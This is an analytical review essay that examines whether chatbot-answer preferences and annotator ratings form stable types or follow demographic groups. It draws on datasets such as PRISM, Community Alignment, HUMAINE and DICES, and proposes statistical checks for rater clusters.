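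People in different countries might still understand the same value differently. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018) examined the concrete examples that people in different countries gave of the same values. In most cases, the examples varied more within countries than between them, and people could usually match an example from another country to the right value. Where countries differed, the researchers could often trace the difference to local circumstances.

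These findings are compatible with the Inglehart-Welzel map, on which countries lie far apart, because its axes summarise differences between national averages and leave out the variation among people in the same country. If 10% of the variation in a value lies between countries, and two countries' averages are two standard deviations apart on the scale of national averages, a random person from the more traditional country would be more traditional than a random person from the other only about 68% of the time. Country is therefore a weak guide to a person's values, and probably a weaker one to their taste in chatbot answers, which depends on much besides values.

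### When no answer divides the raters

Researchers usually build preference datasets by having one or several models answer a prompt a few times and asking people to pick the best answer. In most datasets, researchers do not select the answers to represent different values. Zhang and colleagues argue that the answers are therefore too alike for people's choices to reveal how their values differ.

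The researchers gave the survey's requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o compare each reply with the balanced answer. In English, nearly all the models scored as both secular and self-expressive. When they drew four answers from one model, on average at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably add variety. Using several models adds little variety if they all favor the same values. The models varied somewhat more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

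To fix this, the researchers used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without specifying which values. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer to 60% and the share with at least one survival answer to 53%.

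To find out how much this matters for learning, they used the prompts from PRISM and replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always preferred, for example, the more traditional answer. They then trained Llama models on the judge's choices, and the same judge compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on new prompts. A win rate of 50% means training did not move the model towards the judge's preference. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

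| What the judge preferred | Ordinary answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

With PRISM's own answers, the model learned only a little of each preference, even though the judge was far more consistent than any person. The paper calls this a failure to learn, which is slightly too strong, because 56% and 62% are clearly above chance when the standard errors are about one point. The varied answers worked much better, giving the best result in 31 of 32 cases across four training methods, two model sizes and four values.

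A dataset can therefore show no match between preference types and value groups because none of the answers on offer divided the groups. In the worked example in the first section, A-type raters chose A 80% of the time and B-type raters 20%. Suppose the types differ in this way only when one of the answers is traditional, and all raters otherwise choose each answer half the time. If 15% of the questions include a traditional answer, knowing a rater's type predicts only 54.5% of choices, and knowing their group predicts 51.8%. If 60% of the questions do, the figures are 68% and 57.2%. The raters are the same in both cases, but neither types nor groups would seem to matter in the first dataset.

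This weakens the negative results from PRISM. Eldagla and her co-authors recovered an artificial preference that they had added to the data, but a preference can only be recovered if the recorded answers differ in the relevant way. PRISM could therefore contain many people who would have preferred a religious answer to a question about grief and never saw one.

Similarity between the answers offered is a less convincing explanation for the lack of differences between countries. The five-country survey offered answers that differed in exactly the values on which countries are supposed to differ, and the scores still looked alike across countries. Requests about religion or family might have given a different result.

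### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used varied answers to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose from four answers, three varied and one default. In later turns, all four were varied. People compared answers to prepared prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves, and at least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

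The dataset is much better suited than PRISM to finding preference types, because it contains more choices per person and many people judged the same answers. It also allows a fairer comparison of types with countries. However, the researchers used the survey, not this dataset, for their own comparison of countries.

The people in the dataset are less representative than those in the survey. Men made up 69% of the Indian annotators, and all annotators needed some English to read the instructions. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but not by education or politics. They recruited in two waves, and the second targeted groups that were scarce in the first, so recruitment wave is correlated with demographics. Many annotators over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. The older annotators who finished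 may be unusually comfortable with technology, which could make older people's preferences look more like younger people's than they are.

### HUMAINE: rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

The strongest evidence that a group label matters for chatbot preferences concerns age. It comes from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow of Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. In their evaluation, HUMAINE, 23,404 participants in the US and the UK compared 28 chatbots.

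The researchers recruited people to fill 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. The participant then said which model was better overall and on four specific qualities, or called a tie.

The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and group differences. Each model i has a general skill θᵢ and an adjustment uᵢ for the person judging it, which is the sum of separate adjustments for that person's age band, ethnicity and politics. The advantage of model i over model j is

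η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

and the chances of a win and a tie are

P(i wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where ν captures how readily people call a tie. The model is hierarchical: it also estimates how much the adjustments vary by age, by ethnicity and by politics, and shrinks them towards zero when the data show little variation. Someone who is 25, Hispanic and a Democrat contributes to all three estimates, and the model works out which of the three characteristics goes with which preferences. Finally, the researchers weight the groups to match the census.

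A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, did better among older people than younger ones and ranked first among older people in both countries.

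Chance alone would produce some shift, because the measure counts moves in either direction and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the 22 groups were similar in size (1,848 to 2,636 comparisons each), so chance should have affected the three characteristics about equally. It is unlikely to explain why the shift for age was about twice as large as for the other two.

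### What a shift of 2.8 places means for one person

Ranks exaggerate small differences when models are close in quality. Suppose that, ignoring ties, each model beats the one just below it 51% of the time. The top model would then beat the bottom one about 75% of the time, but moving up three places would raise a model's chance of beating a previously equal rival only from 50% to 53%. If older people chose one of two models 53% of the time and younger people chose it 47% of the time, age would provide about 0.002 nats of information about a choice, the same amount that country provided in DICES. This difference might still matter to a developer deciding which model to offer older customers, but it would hardly help predict what a particular customer likes.

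As in PRISM, the difference between groups may also reflect what people asked about. Both models in a comparison received the same messages, but older and younger people could choose different topics, and the statistical model has no term for topic. Petrova and colleagues used a language model to classify every conversation by topic (health was the most common, at 12.9%), so they could use these labels to compare age groups within a topic.

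The HUMAINE researchers fixed the groups before they looked at any preferences. Their model can adjust for a person's age, ethnicity and politics, but not for a type inferred from ratings. HUMAINE therefore shows that age groups differ on average, and that age matters more than ethnicity or politics. It doesn't show that an algorithm sorting people by their ratings would find age groups, or that age is the largest source of disagreement. For example, a preference for short answers could divide people much more sharply than age does and still be equally common at every age.

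The data could not answer that question anyway. The study reports 119,890 judgements, but each comparison produced five of them, one overall and one for each quality. That leaves about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per person. A single comparison can't show whether someone's preferences are consistent, so a clustering algorithm would have almost nothing to work with. Spreading the comparisons over so many people gives good averages for groups but little information about individuals.

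People also rated 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety as ties, compared with 10% for the overall verdict. Either the models behaved alike or the conversations rarely tested these qualities. Both would have made differences between groups hard to detect.

### Age and politics together

The HUMAINE model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on Republicans as on Democrats. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption by calculating how often people in each combined age and political group called a tie, then comparing these rates with what the separate effects of age and politics would predict. The mismatch, or interaction, accounted for 7.0% of the variation in tie rates between these groups in the US and 35.2% in the UK. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the UK's larger number of parties may explain the difference.

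These percentages concern how readily people call a tie, not which models they prefer, so they are at best indirect evidence about preferences. They also sound larger than they are. The average departure from the prediction was 0.4 percentage points in the US and 1.0 in the UK. A typical combination had 400 to 650 observations, and people called ties about 11% of the time, so chance alone would produce average departures of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points in either country. The difference between the UK and the US may therefore be due to chance.

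A better test would let a model's skill depend on combinations of age and politics. HUMAINE leaves out these combinations to keep the results easy to interpret and to avoid fitting noise. If young conservatives and young liberals liked different models, HUMAINE would show only their average.

### Models tuned on different groups' ratings

Even small average differences might matter if training passes them on to a model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,095 participants from the US and Germany. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

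The answers were more varied than usual. The prompts were all about gender, and the researchers had a model without safety training answer them under different instructions, such as replying as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant's five answers came from the same pool of 1,761, so differences between groups cannot come from participants choosing different questions.

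Some groups did rate differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. The abstract describes this as men rating answers "18% less toxic", but the difference is smaller than that sounds. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 35% of men did. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

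Age affected only helpfulness ratings, and not consistently. People aged 51 to 60 rated answers as less helpful than people under 31 did, but people over 60 did not differ significantly from the under-31 group. This gives little support to the age effect in HUMAINE, although the two studies measured different things and only 46 participants in this study were over 60.

The researchers then tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. GPT-4o mini scored the tuned models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

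| Groups compared | Quality | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and each appeared only in the quality whose ratings were used in training. For example, the models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness.

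Ali and colleagues used the same number of ratings from each group because the sample had 748 White participants and only 138 Black ones, and a model trained on five times as much data would probably have differed for that reason alone. This also makes the training sets small, since 138 people giving five answers each can supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

However, the same number of ratings from each group may not be equally informative. DPO learns from pairs in which one answer has a higher rating than another, so a group that rates most answers favourably supplies fewer clear contrasts for the model to learn from. This may explain why models tuned on ratings from Black and conservative participants showed less emotional awareness, even though these participants saw more of it in the answers. The models may have diverged because some groups rated more strictly than others,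 not because the groups wanted different answers.

The significance tests also don't account for chance differences in who took part. Pooling seven models shows that the result doesn't depend on a particular model, but all seven were trained on the same people's ratings. A different group of 138 Black participants might have produced a different gap. Agreement within the groups was limited (Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants), so the choice of participants could matter a good deal.

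The differences are small compared with the overall effect of tuning. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings. How the researchers combined the ratings also seemed to matter more than whose ratings they used. Replacing individual ratings with a majority vote cut the reduction to 0.158. But the amounts of training data also differed, because a majority vote turns about three ratings of each answer into one.

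A control with random groups would show how much of the divergence comes from demographics. The researchers could repeatedly draw two random sets of participants, each as large as the groups in the real comparison, and tune a model on each set. If those models usually differed by 0.04 or 0.05, the gaps in the table would be weak evidence of differences by gender, politics or race.

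## What clusters that match no group can mean

Random groups are a useful control for clusters too, because a clustering algorithm returns clusters even from data that contain none. When a cluster matches no recorded group, as with the tolerance clusters in DICES, it may have found a kind of person that nobody thought to record. But it may also reflect how strictly people rate, how researchers gathered the data, how carelessly people answered, or where the algorithm happened to cut a continuous spread of raters. These explanations predict different things:

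| Explanation of the clusters | After removing strictness | When the same people rate again | On new topics | Most telling observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating strictness | Disappear | Return | Carry over | Raters who object to little object only to things that strict raters also object to |
| Taste in style | Remain | Return | Carry over | Changing an answer's length or tone, but not its content, changes people's choices |
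| Unrecorded values | Remain | Return | Carry over only where the value matters | A new survey question predicts the cluster |
| Data gathering | May remain | Change if the procedure changes | Depends on the procedure | Clusters match recruitment waves or batches of texts |
| Unstable judgement | May remain | Mostly fall apart | Mostly fall apart | People contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict others |
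| Continuous spread | Remain if the spread is in taste | People near a boundary switch | Carry over | Members of one cluster still differ consistently |

### Strictness in sexism ratings

In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, the clusters could capture little except strictness. The researchers described each of 348 raters of English tweets by three numbers: the share of tweets the rater called sexist, how often the rater agreed with the majority, and label entropy, which measures how evenly the rater's answers split between yes and no. An algorithm then used these numbers to sort the raters into three clusters.

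| Raters | Tweets called sexist | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 21.5% | 86.5% |
| 224 | 43.8% | 86.8% |
| 49 | 63.5% | 72.4% |

None of the three numbers shows which tweets a person called sexist. Entropy adds little because it can be calculated from the first number, the share of tweets a person called sexist, and is the same whether that share is 20% or 80%. The strictest cluster's low agreement with the majority is also mostly a result of strictness. The majority called about 39% of the English test tweets sexist, so anyone who says yes to 64% must disagree with it on at least 24% of tweets, whatever their views on sexism. Members of this cluster disagreed on 28%. The calculation is rough because raters saw different tweets, but it leaves little disagreement that a distinctive idea of sexism could explain.

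The researchers compared the clusters with gender and age. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was below 0.07 for both. The highest value for any label was 0.13, for ethnicity. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), also found no significant effect of gender or age on sexism ratings, but found large effects of ethnicity and region. The odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators, while the odds for annotators from Africa were only 0.06 times those for the comparison region. For a Black annotator from Africa, these two effects would largely offset each other (5.5 × 0.06 = 0.33). Tests of one label at a time can miss effects like these, although estimates this extreme may be based on only a few people.

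### Equal taste, different standards

Suppose 20 people score three chatbot answers from 1 to 10. They all like answer A best and answer C least, but ten of them are lenient and ten are strict.

| Raters | A | B | C | Average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lenient | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | +2, 0, −2 |
| Ten strict | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | +2, 0, −2 |

An algorithm finds two perfectly separate clusters in the raw scores but only one in the pairwise choices, because all 20 people choose A over B, B over C and A over C. Subtracting each person's average score also leaves a single cluster.

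Subtracting averages does not work for yes-or-no ratings. Suppose people approve of any answer they would score 5 or higher. The lenient raters approve of all three answers and the strict ones only of A. After subtraction, the lenient raters have 0, 0, 0 and the strict ones have +0.67, −0.33, −0.33, so there are still two clusters although everyone ranks the answers identically. For such data, it is better to fit a model that gives each rater a strictness s and each item a severity v,

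P(rater objects to item) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + v))

and then to cluster what the model fails to explain. If strictness is the whole story, nothing systematic will be left. The sexism labels are of this kind, and the DICES ratings, with their three categories, pose the same problem.

Real raters differ in strictness about as much as those in the example. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. The share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%, so researchers need to adjust for each rater's spread as well as their average. The raters agreed more closely when they compared pairs, but their habits still differed. Some never called a tie, while others did so a quarter of the time.

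Raters can also differ in both strictness and taste. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters who scored the output of several AI systems had averages of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Two of them had a weak positive correlation (0.17) but a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.11, which is worse than chance, because alpha is lowered by differences in average score that don't affect correlation. The analysis also found that the raters favoured different systems, by far more than random variation would produce. Adjusting for strictness would therefore still leave a disagreement worth studying, though three people are too few to form types.

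### Style and values that nobody asked about

Style preferences are a natural explanation for clusters of chatbot users, such as the PRISM clusters that seemed to differ over whether answers should be simple or nuanced. People distinguish style from substance when they describe what they want. When Kirk and colleagues grouped the stated preferences in PRISM-X, some groups concerned only style, such as being concise, serious or funny, while others concerned factual truth. However, these are groups of statements rather than people, and one person can want both brevity and truth.

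In ordinary data, longer answers tend to contain more information, so raters in a cluster that prefers them may care about completeness, not length. An experiment could separate the two preferences by giving people a short and a long version of an answer with the same content.

Clusters may also reflect values the survey didn't ask about. Some raters might think a chatbot should never comment on religion, or that adults should be free to read anything, and their age, gender and country would not reveal this. To test such an explanation, researchers would have to ask new raters about the suspected value and check whether their answers predict their cluster. Reading a language model's description of the cluster isn't enough, because the model can usually find some value that fits a set of ratings.

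People may also share the same values but understand the question differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the questions would not expose the difference, but asking people to explain their ratings might. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) uses datasets in which annotators explained every decision. It checks that individual annotators have stable habits before modelling them, but each dataset has only four annotators.

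It is uncertain whether chatbot preferences reflect any stable individual taste. Eldagla and colleagues' null result on PRISM may have come from too little data per person, but they found the same in Community Alignment, with 200 people who had made a median of 225 comparisons each. Dropping each person's individual preferences from the model changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Restricting the analysis to people with at least 250 comparisons did not help. For 60 new people, adapting the model to five of their choices lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points.

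This makes strong, general tastes in style unlikely in these data, since a consistent preference for short answers, for example, should be easy to detect in 225 choices. However, the answers were first processed by a system built to score general quality, which may discard features on which people differ before they reach the model.

### How researchers gathered the data

Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward model on the choices of about 770 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment. It performed much worse on unseen people with at most a secondary education. Most of those people had joined in a separate recruitment wave, so the gap may not be an effect of education.

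| Share of all annotators | At most secondary education | More education |
|---|---|---|
| First recruitment wave | 2% | 85% |
| Second recruitment wave | 13% | 1% or less |

The second wave was designed to recruit less educated people. Its members might have had different instructions, pay or motivation, or less practice with the software. Verhoeven and his co-authors found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics people discussed, and they treat the wave as an artefact of the dataset.

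The data are not enough to support that conclusion, because education and wave almost coincide. The best comparison would be between people with the same education in different waves, but only about 15 people in the first wave had at most a secondary education. People in the second wave may have had different tastes because of their education, or they may have chosen more randomly, which would also make their choices hard to predict. Recruiting people of all education levels in both waves would have made it possible to tell which explanation was right.

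A cluster can appear to match no group if researchers do not record which wave of data collection each rater belonged to. Raters in one wave who received slightly different instructions could rate alike and still vary as much in age and gender as everyone else.

The sexism ratings have a similar weakness. The 348 raters worked in 58 groups of six, and each group judged its own set of about 57 tweets. Someone who said yes to 22% of tweets may have been lenient or seen milder tweets. The researchers left tweet content out of the clustering because including it would have reproduced the groups of six, but the share of yes answers also depends on content.

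One result suggests that raters' clusters depend partly on which tweets they saw. All six raters of one set of 57 tweets were in the cluster that said yes least often. If cluster membership had nothing to do with the tweets, the chance of this happening in at least one of the 58 groups would be about 1 in 200. But the tweets are unlikely to explain everything. If the researchers had distributed them at random, the share of sexist tweets would typically have varied by at most six or seven percentage points between groups, whereas raters' shares of yes answers varied by about 16.

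### People who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that all ratings express preferences. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that many people answer questions they have no opinion about and give a different answer when asked again. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone gave identical answers from the same model to the same prompt scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

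The 44 cases do not give an error rate, because the researchers selected them from 136 similar pairs that were already at least 15 points apart, keeping those in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They don't report how many identical answers received similar scores. Of all 683 similar pairs, 20% were at least 15 points apart, but many of those involved different answers.

The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference. Another 14 were preferences constructed on the spot, four were errors such as not reading the answer, and one was a real but unsettled view. These labels depend largely on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could care about the content, so every case involving a greeting became a non-attitude. Several of the printed examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the slider, so some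 people may have left one slider untouched, which would be an interface fault rather than a lack of opinion.

Random answers alone should not produce clusters that predict new ratings, but some people may answer more randomly than others and form their own cluster. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. An algorithm could easily label these people tolerant. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a cluster of careless raters would also match no recorded group.

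The link between inconsistency and tolerance may be partly arithmetic. If most of the prompts are harmful, a careful rater will average well above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, while a rater who answers at random will average about 50. Either way, the tolerant clusters in DICES should be checked for careless raters, even though the dataset's makers had already removed the worst ones.

Asking people to repeat the same comparisons directly tests how consistent their ratings are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were least consistent when they had first judged one answer only slightly better.

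The 68% agreement between sessions limits how well any preference type could predict choices. If someone picks their usual favourite with probability p, two sessions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 68% when p is 80%. Ignoring ties, even someone with perfect knowledge of people's tastes could therefore predict at most about 80% of such choices. With 75 comparisons, the 68% is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

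Larger projects can plan for repeat labels from the start. In *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech* (2021), each tweet was labelled twice, and in 10% of cases the same person gave both labels. People agreed with themselves more often than with one another, as we would expect if their standards were stable, but their agreement with themselves was still far from perfect.

### A continuous spread cut into pieces

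People may differ consistently without falling into types. An algorithm can divide adults by height into short, medium and tall, and the division helps predict who can reach a shelf, but there are no gaps between the three groups. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) makes this point about altruism, which earlier research found to vary continuously. Dividing people into "good" and "evil" therefore reduces that scale to two coarse bins.

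The sexism clusters look like pieces of a continuous spread. Each of the 49 people in the strictest cluster judged 57 tweets. If they all had the same tendency to say yes, chance would make their rates vary by about six points. The rates actually varied by 15 points, so their tendencies differed considerably. For the Spanish tweets, two clusters scored best on the usual statistical criterion, but the researchers chose three because the two-cluster version grouped people who said yes to 7% of tweets with people who said yes to 89%.

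That criterion, the silhouette score, measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the next one, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.43 for the three English clusters and 0.35 for the three Spanish ones. If people were spread evenly along a line with no gaps, cutting the line in half would give a score of about 0.63. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used more than one feature, but it shows that a fairly high silhouette score doesn't prove that there are separate types.

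The DICES results of Sorensen and colleagues also fit a continuous spread well. If people followed a bell curve along one dimension, splitting them into two clusters at the best point would keep 64% of the variance. The table compares that figure with the share of usable information that the actual clusters kept.

| Number of clusters | One bell-shaped dimension | DICES safety ratings | Political survey |
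|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 60% | 51% (56% in the paper's detailed results) |
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| 8 | 97% | 93% | 77% |

If DICES contained exactly two types, two clusters would have kept nearly all the usable information, and more clusters would have added almost none. The figures resemble those expected if raters differed along a single scale of tolerance. The comparison is between variance and usable information, which are different measures, so the close agreement may be partly luck. In the political survey, extra clusters added less, which suggests one strong dimension and many weaker ones.

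To test directly whether the clusters are real types, one could predict held-out ratings from each person's cluster alone, and then from the cluster and the person's position within it. If the types are real, adding the position should not improve the predictions.

### Checking that clusters are real

A model's close fit to its training data is poor evidence of preference types. In Eldagla's tests, LoRe, an earlier method that also gives each person individual weights, matched 99.5% of the Community Alignment choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones. A model that did not distinguish between individuals matched 64% of the new choices.

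One way to check whether the types are real is to divide each person's ratings into two halves, cluster the raters separately on each half, and compare the results using the adjusted Rand index. Wrongly assigned raters will lower the index even if the types are real. In the worked example with A-type and B-type raters, the index would be about 0.61 with five answers in each half and 0.39 with three. Researchers should therefore compare the index with the value real types would produce from the same amount of data, rather than with a perfect score of 1.

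A split-half check should also test whether the differences between people are stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, reports split-half reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966, but these show that the average preference is stable, which would be true even if every person had identical tastes.

Predicting ratings on new topics is a harder test. Researchers could assign people to clusters using conversations about violence and then predict their ratings of conversations about religion. Clusters that reflect only general strictness would also predict these ratings, so researchers learn more about taste if they remove strictness first. A cluster that predicts ratings from violence to crime but not to religion probably reflects a narrower value. *Who and What?* (2026) gives a reason to expect narrow effects. It finds that much of the variation in labels comes from individuals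 reacting differently to certain items, rather than from their recorded characteristics or the items alone.

Shuffled data show how much structure would appear by chance:

1. For each item, deal its ratings out at random among the people who rated it. This preserves how severe the ratings of each item are, but not who gave them.
2. Cluster the shuffled raters in the same way as the real ones, and measure how well the clusters predict held-out ratings.
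3. Repeat this many times and compare the real result with the range of shuffled ones.

If the real clusters predict better than clusters from shuffled data, people differ consistently, but they may differ only in strictness, since shuffling removes that difference too. To test whether they also differ in taste, researchers can simulate raters who differ only in strictness and check whether the real clusters predict better than the simulated ones.

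Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, also use random groups. They measure polarisation, which is high when a comment's ratings gather around two separate points. For each comment, they compare the polarisation within real groups to the average within random groups of the same sizes. In four datasets, including both sets of DICES ratings, gender and race consistently explained some of the polarisation. Groups may therefore matter for particular comments even when clusters based on raters' overall behaviour don't match them.

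They also searched for any group of at least three raters that would remove a comment's polarisation. They always found one in DICES, but this is weak evidence of hidden types, because among 70 or more raters, three will almost always agree. In Kumar's toxicity data, where each comment has only five raters, they often found none. A grouping chosen after looking at the ratings can explain nearly anything, so it needs to be tested on ratings that weren't used to choose it.

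### Representing people by types they did not choose

Sorensen and his co-authors argue on moral grounds that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse on reflection than by the groups they belong to. They appeal to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose, such as their country of birth or the economic opportunities they grew up with. People can at least partly choose their values. Representing people by their values could also avoid false generalisations, such as assuming that an older woman wants what older women want on average.

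The argument is persuasive for values that people have stated or approved, but much weaker for inferred types, because nobody chooses to be put in a cluster either. If the clusters mostly reflect how strict or careless the raters were, they don't describe values. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that profiles are guesses and that people may not want their values exposed. They suggest letting people edit their own profiles, which would bring the method closer to the ideal behind the argument.

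Types can also lead to false generalisations. The sexism study trained one language model to represent each cluster. When the researchers trained the models only on what set each cluster apart, the model for the most lenient cluster labelled 1.5% of tweets sexist, although its members labelled 21.5% sexist. The model for the strictest cluster labelled 95.3% sexist, compared with 63.5% for its members. These gaps mostly closed when the researchers added examples on which the clusters agreed. In small clusters, the "majority" label for many tweets came from a single person.

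The main objection to relying on types is that it is hard to check whether a model treats an unnamed type fairly. Suppose a content filter makes mistakes on 5% of posts for four fifths of users and on 25% for the remaining fifth. If that fifth is spread evenly across ages, genders and countries, every demographic group will have an error rate of 9%, and comparing groups won't reveal the difference.

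*Are you sure?* (2025) proposes an audit that clusters annotators by how uncertain a model is about their judgements, and considers the model fair if the clusters have similar demographic make-ups. This can show whether uncertainty falls mainly on one recorded group, but a model would pass even if it served badly a cluster that cut across demographic groups. The audit also requires demographic labels, though the clustering does not use them.

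A developer with enough ratings can calculate the filter's error rate for each cluster, and in this example would find the gap that the group audit missed. Outsiders would find this much harder. A regulator can recruit older users or Black users to test a product, but to recruit members of "cluster 3" it would first have to collect people's ratings and run the developer's algorithm. The members don't know that they belong together, so they can't complain as a group. And if the developer fits the model again, the cluster may have different members.

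Where past ratings are available and the clusters pass the tests above, types may predict what someone will find harmful or helpful better than labels do. But labels are still needed to find out whether a model disadvantages groups that already face discrimination, which is why Sorensen and his co-authors recommend continuing to collect them. A developer that uses types to make decisions about people should at least publish how it assigns types, report error rates for each type, and let people see and contest their assignment.
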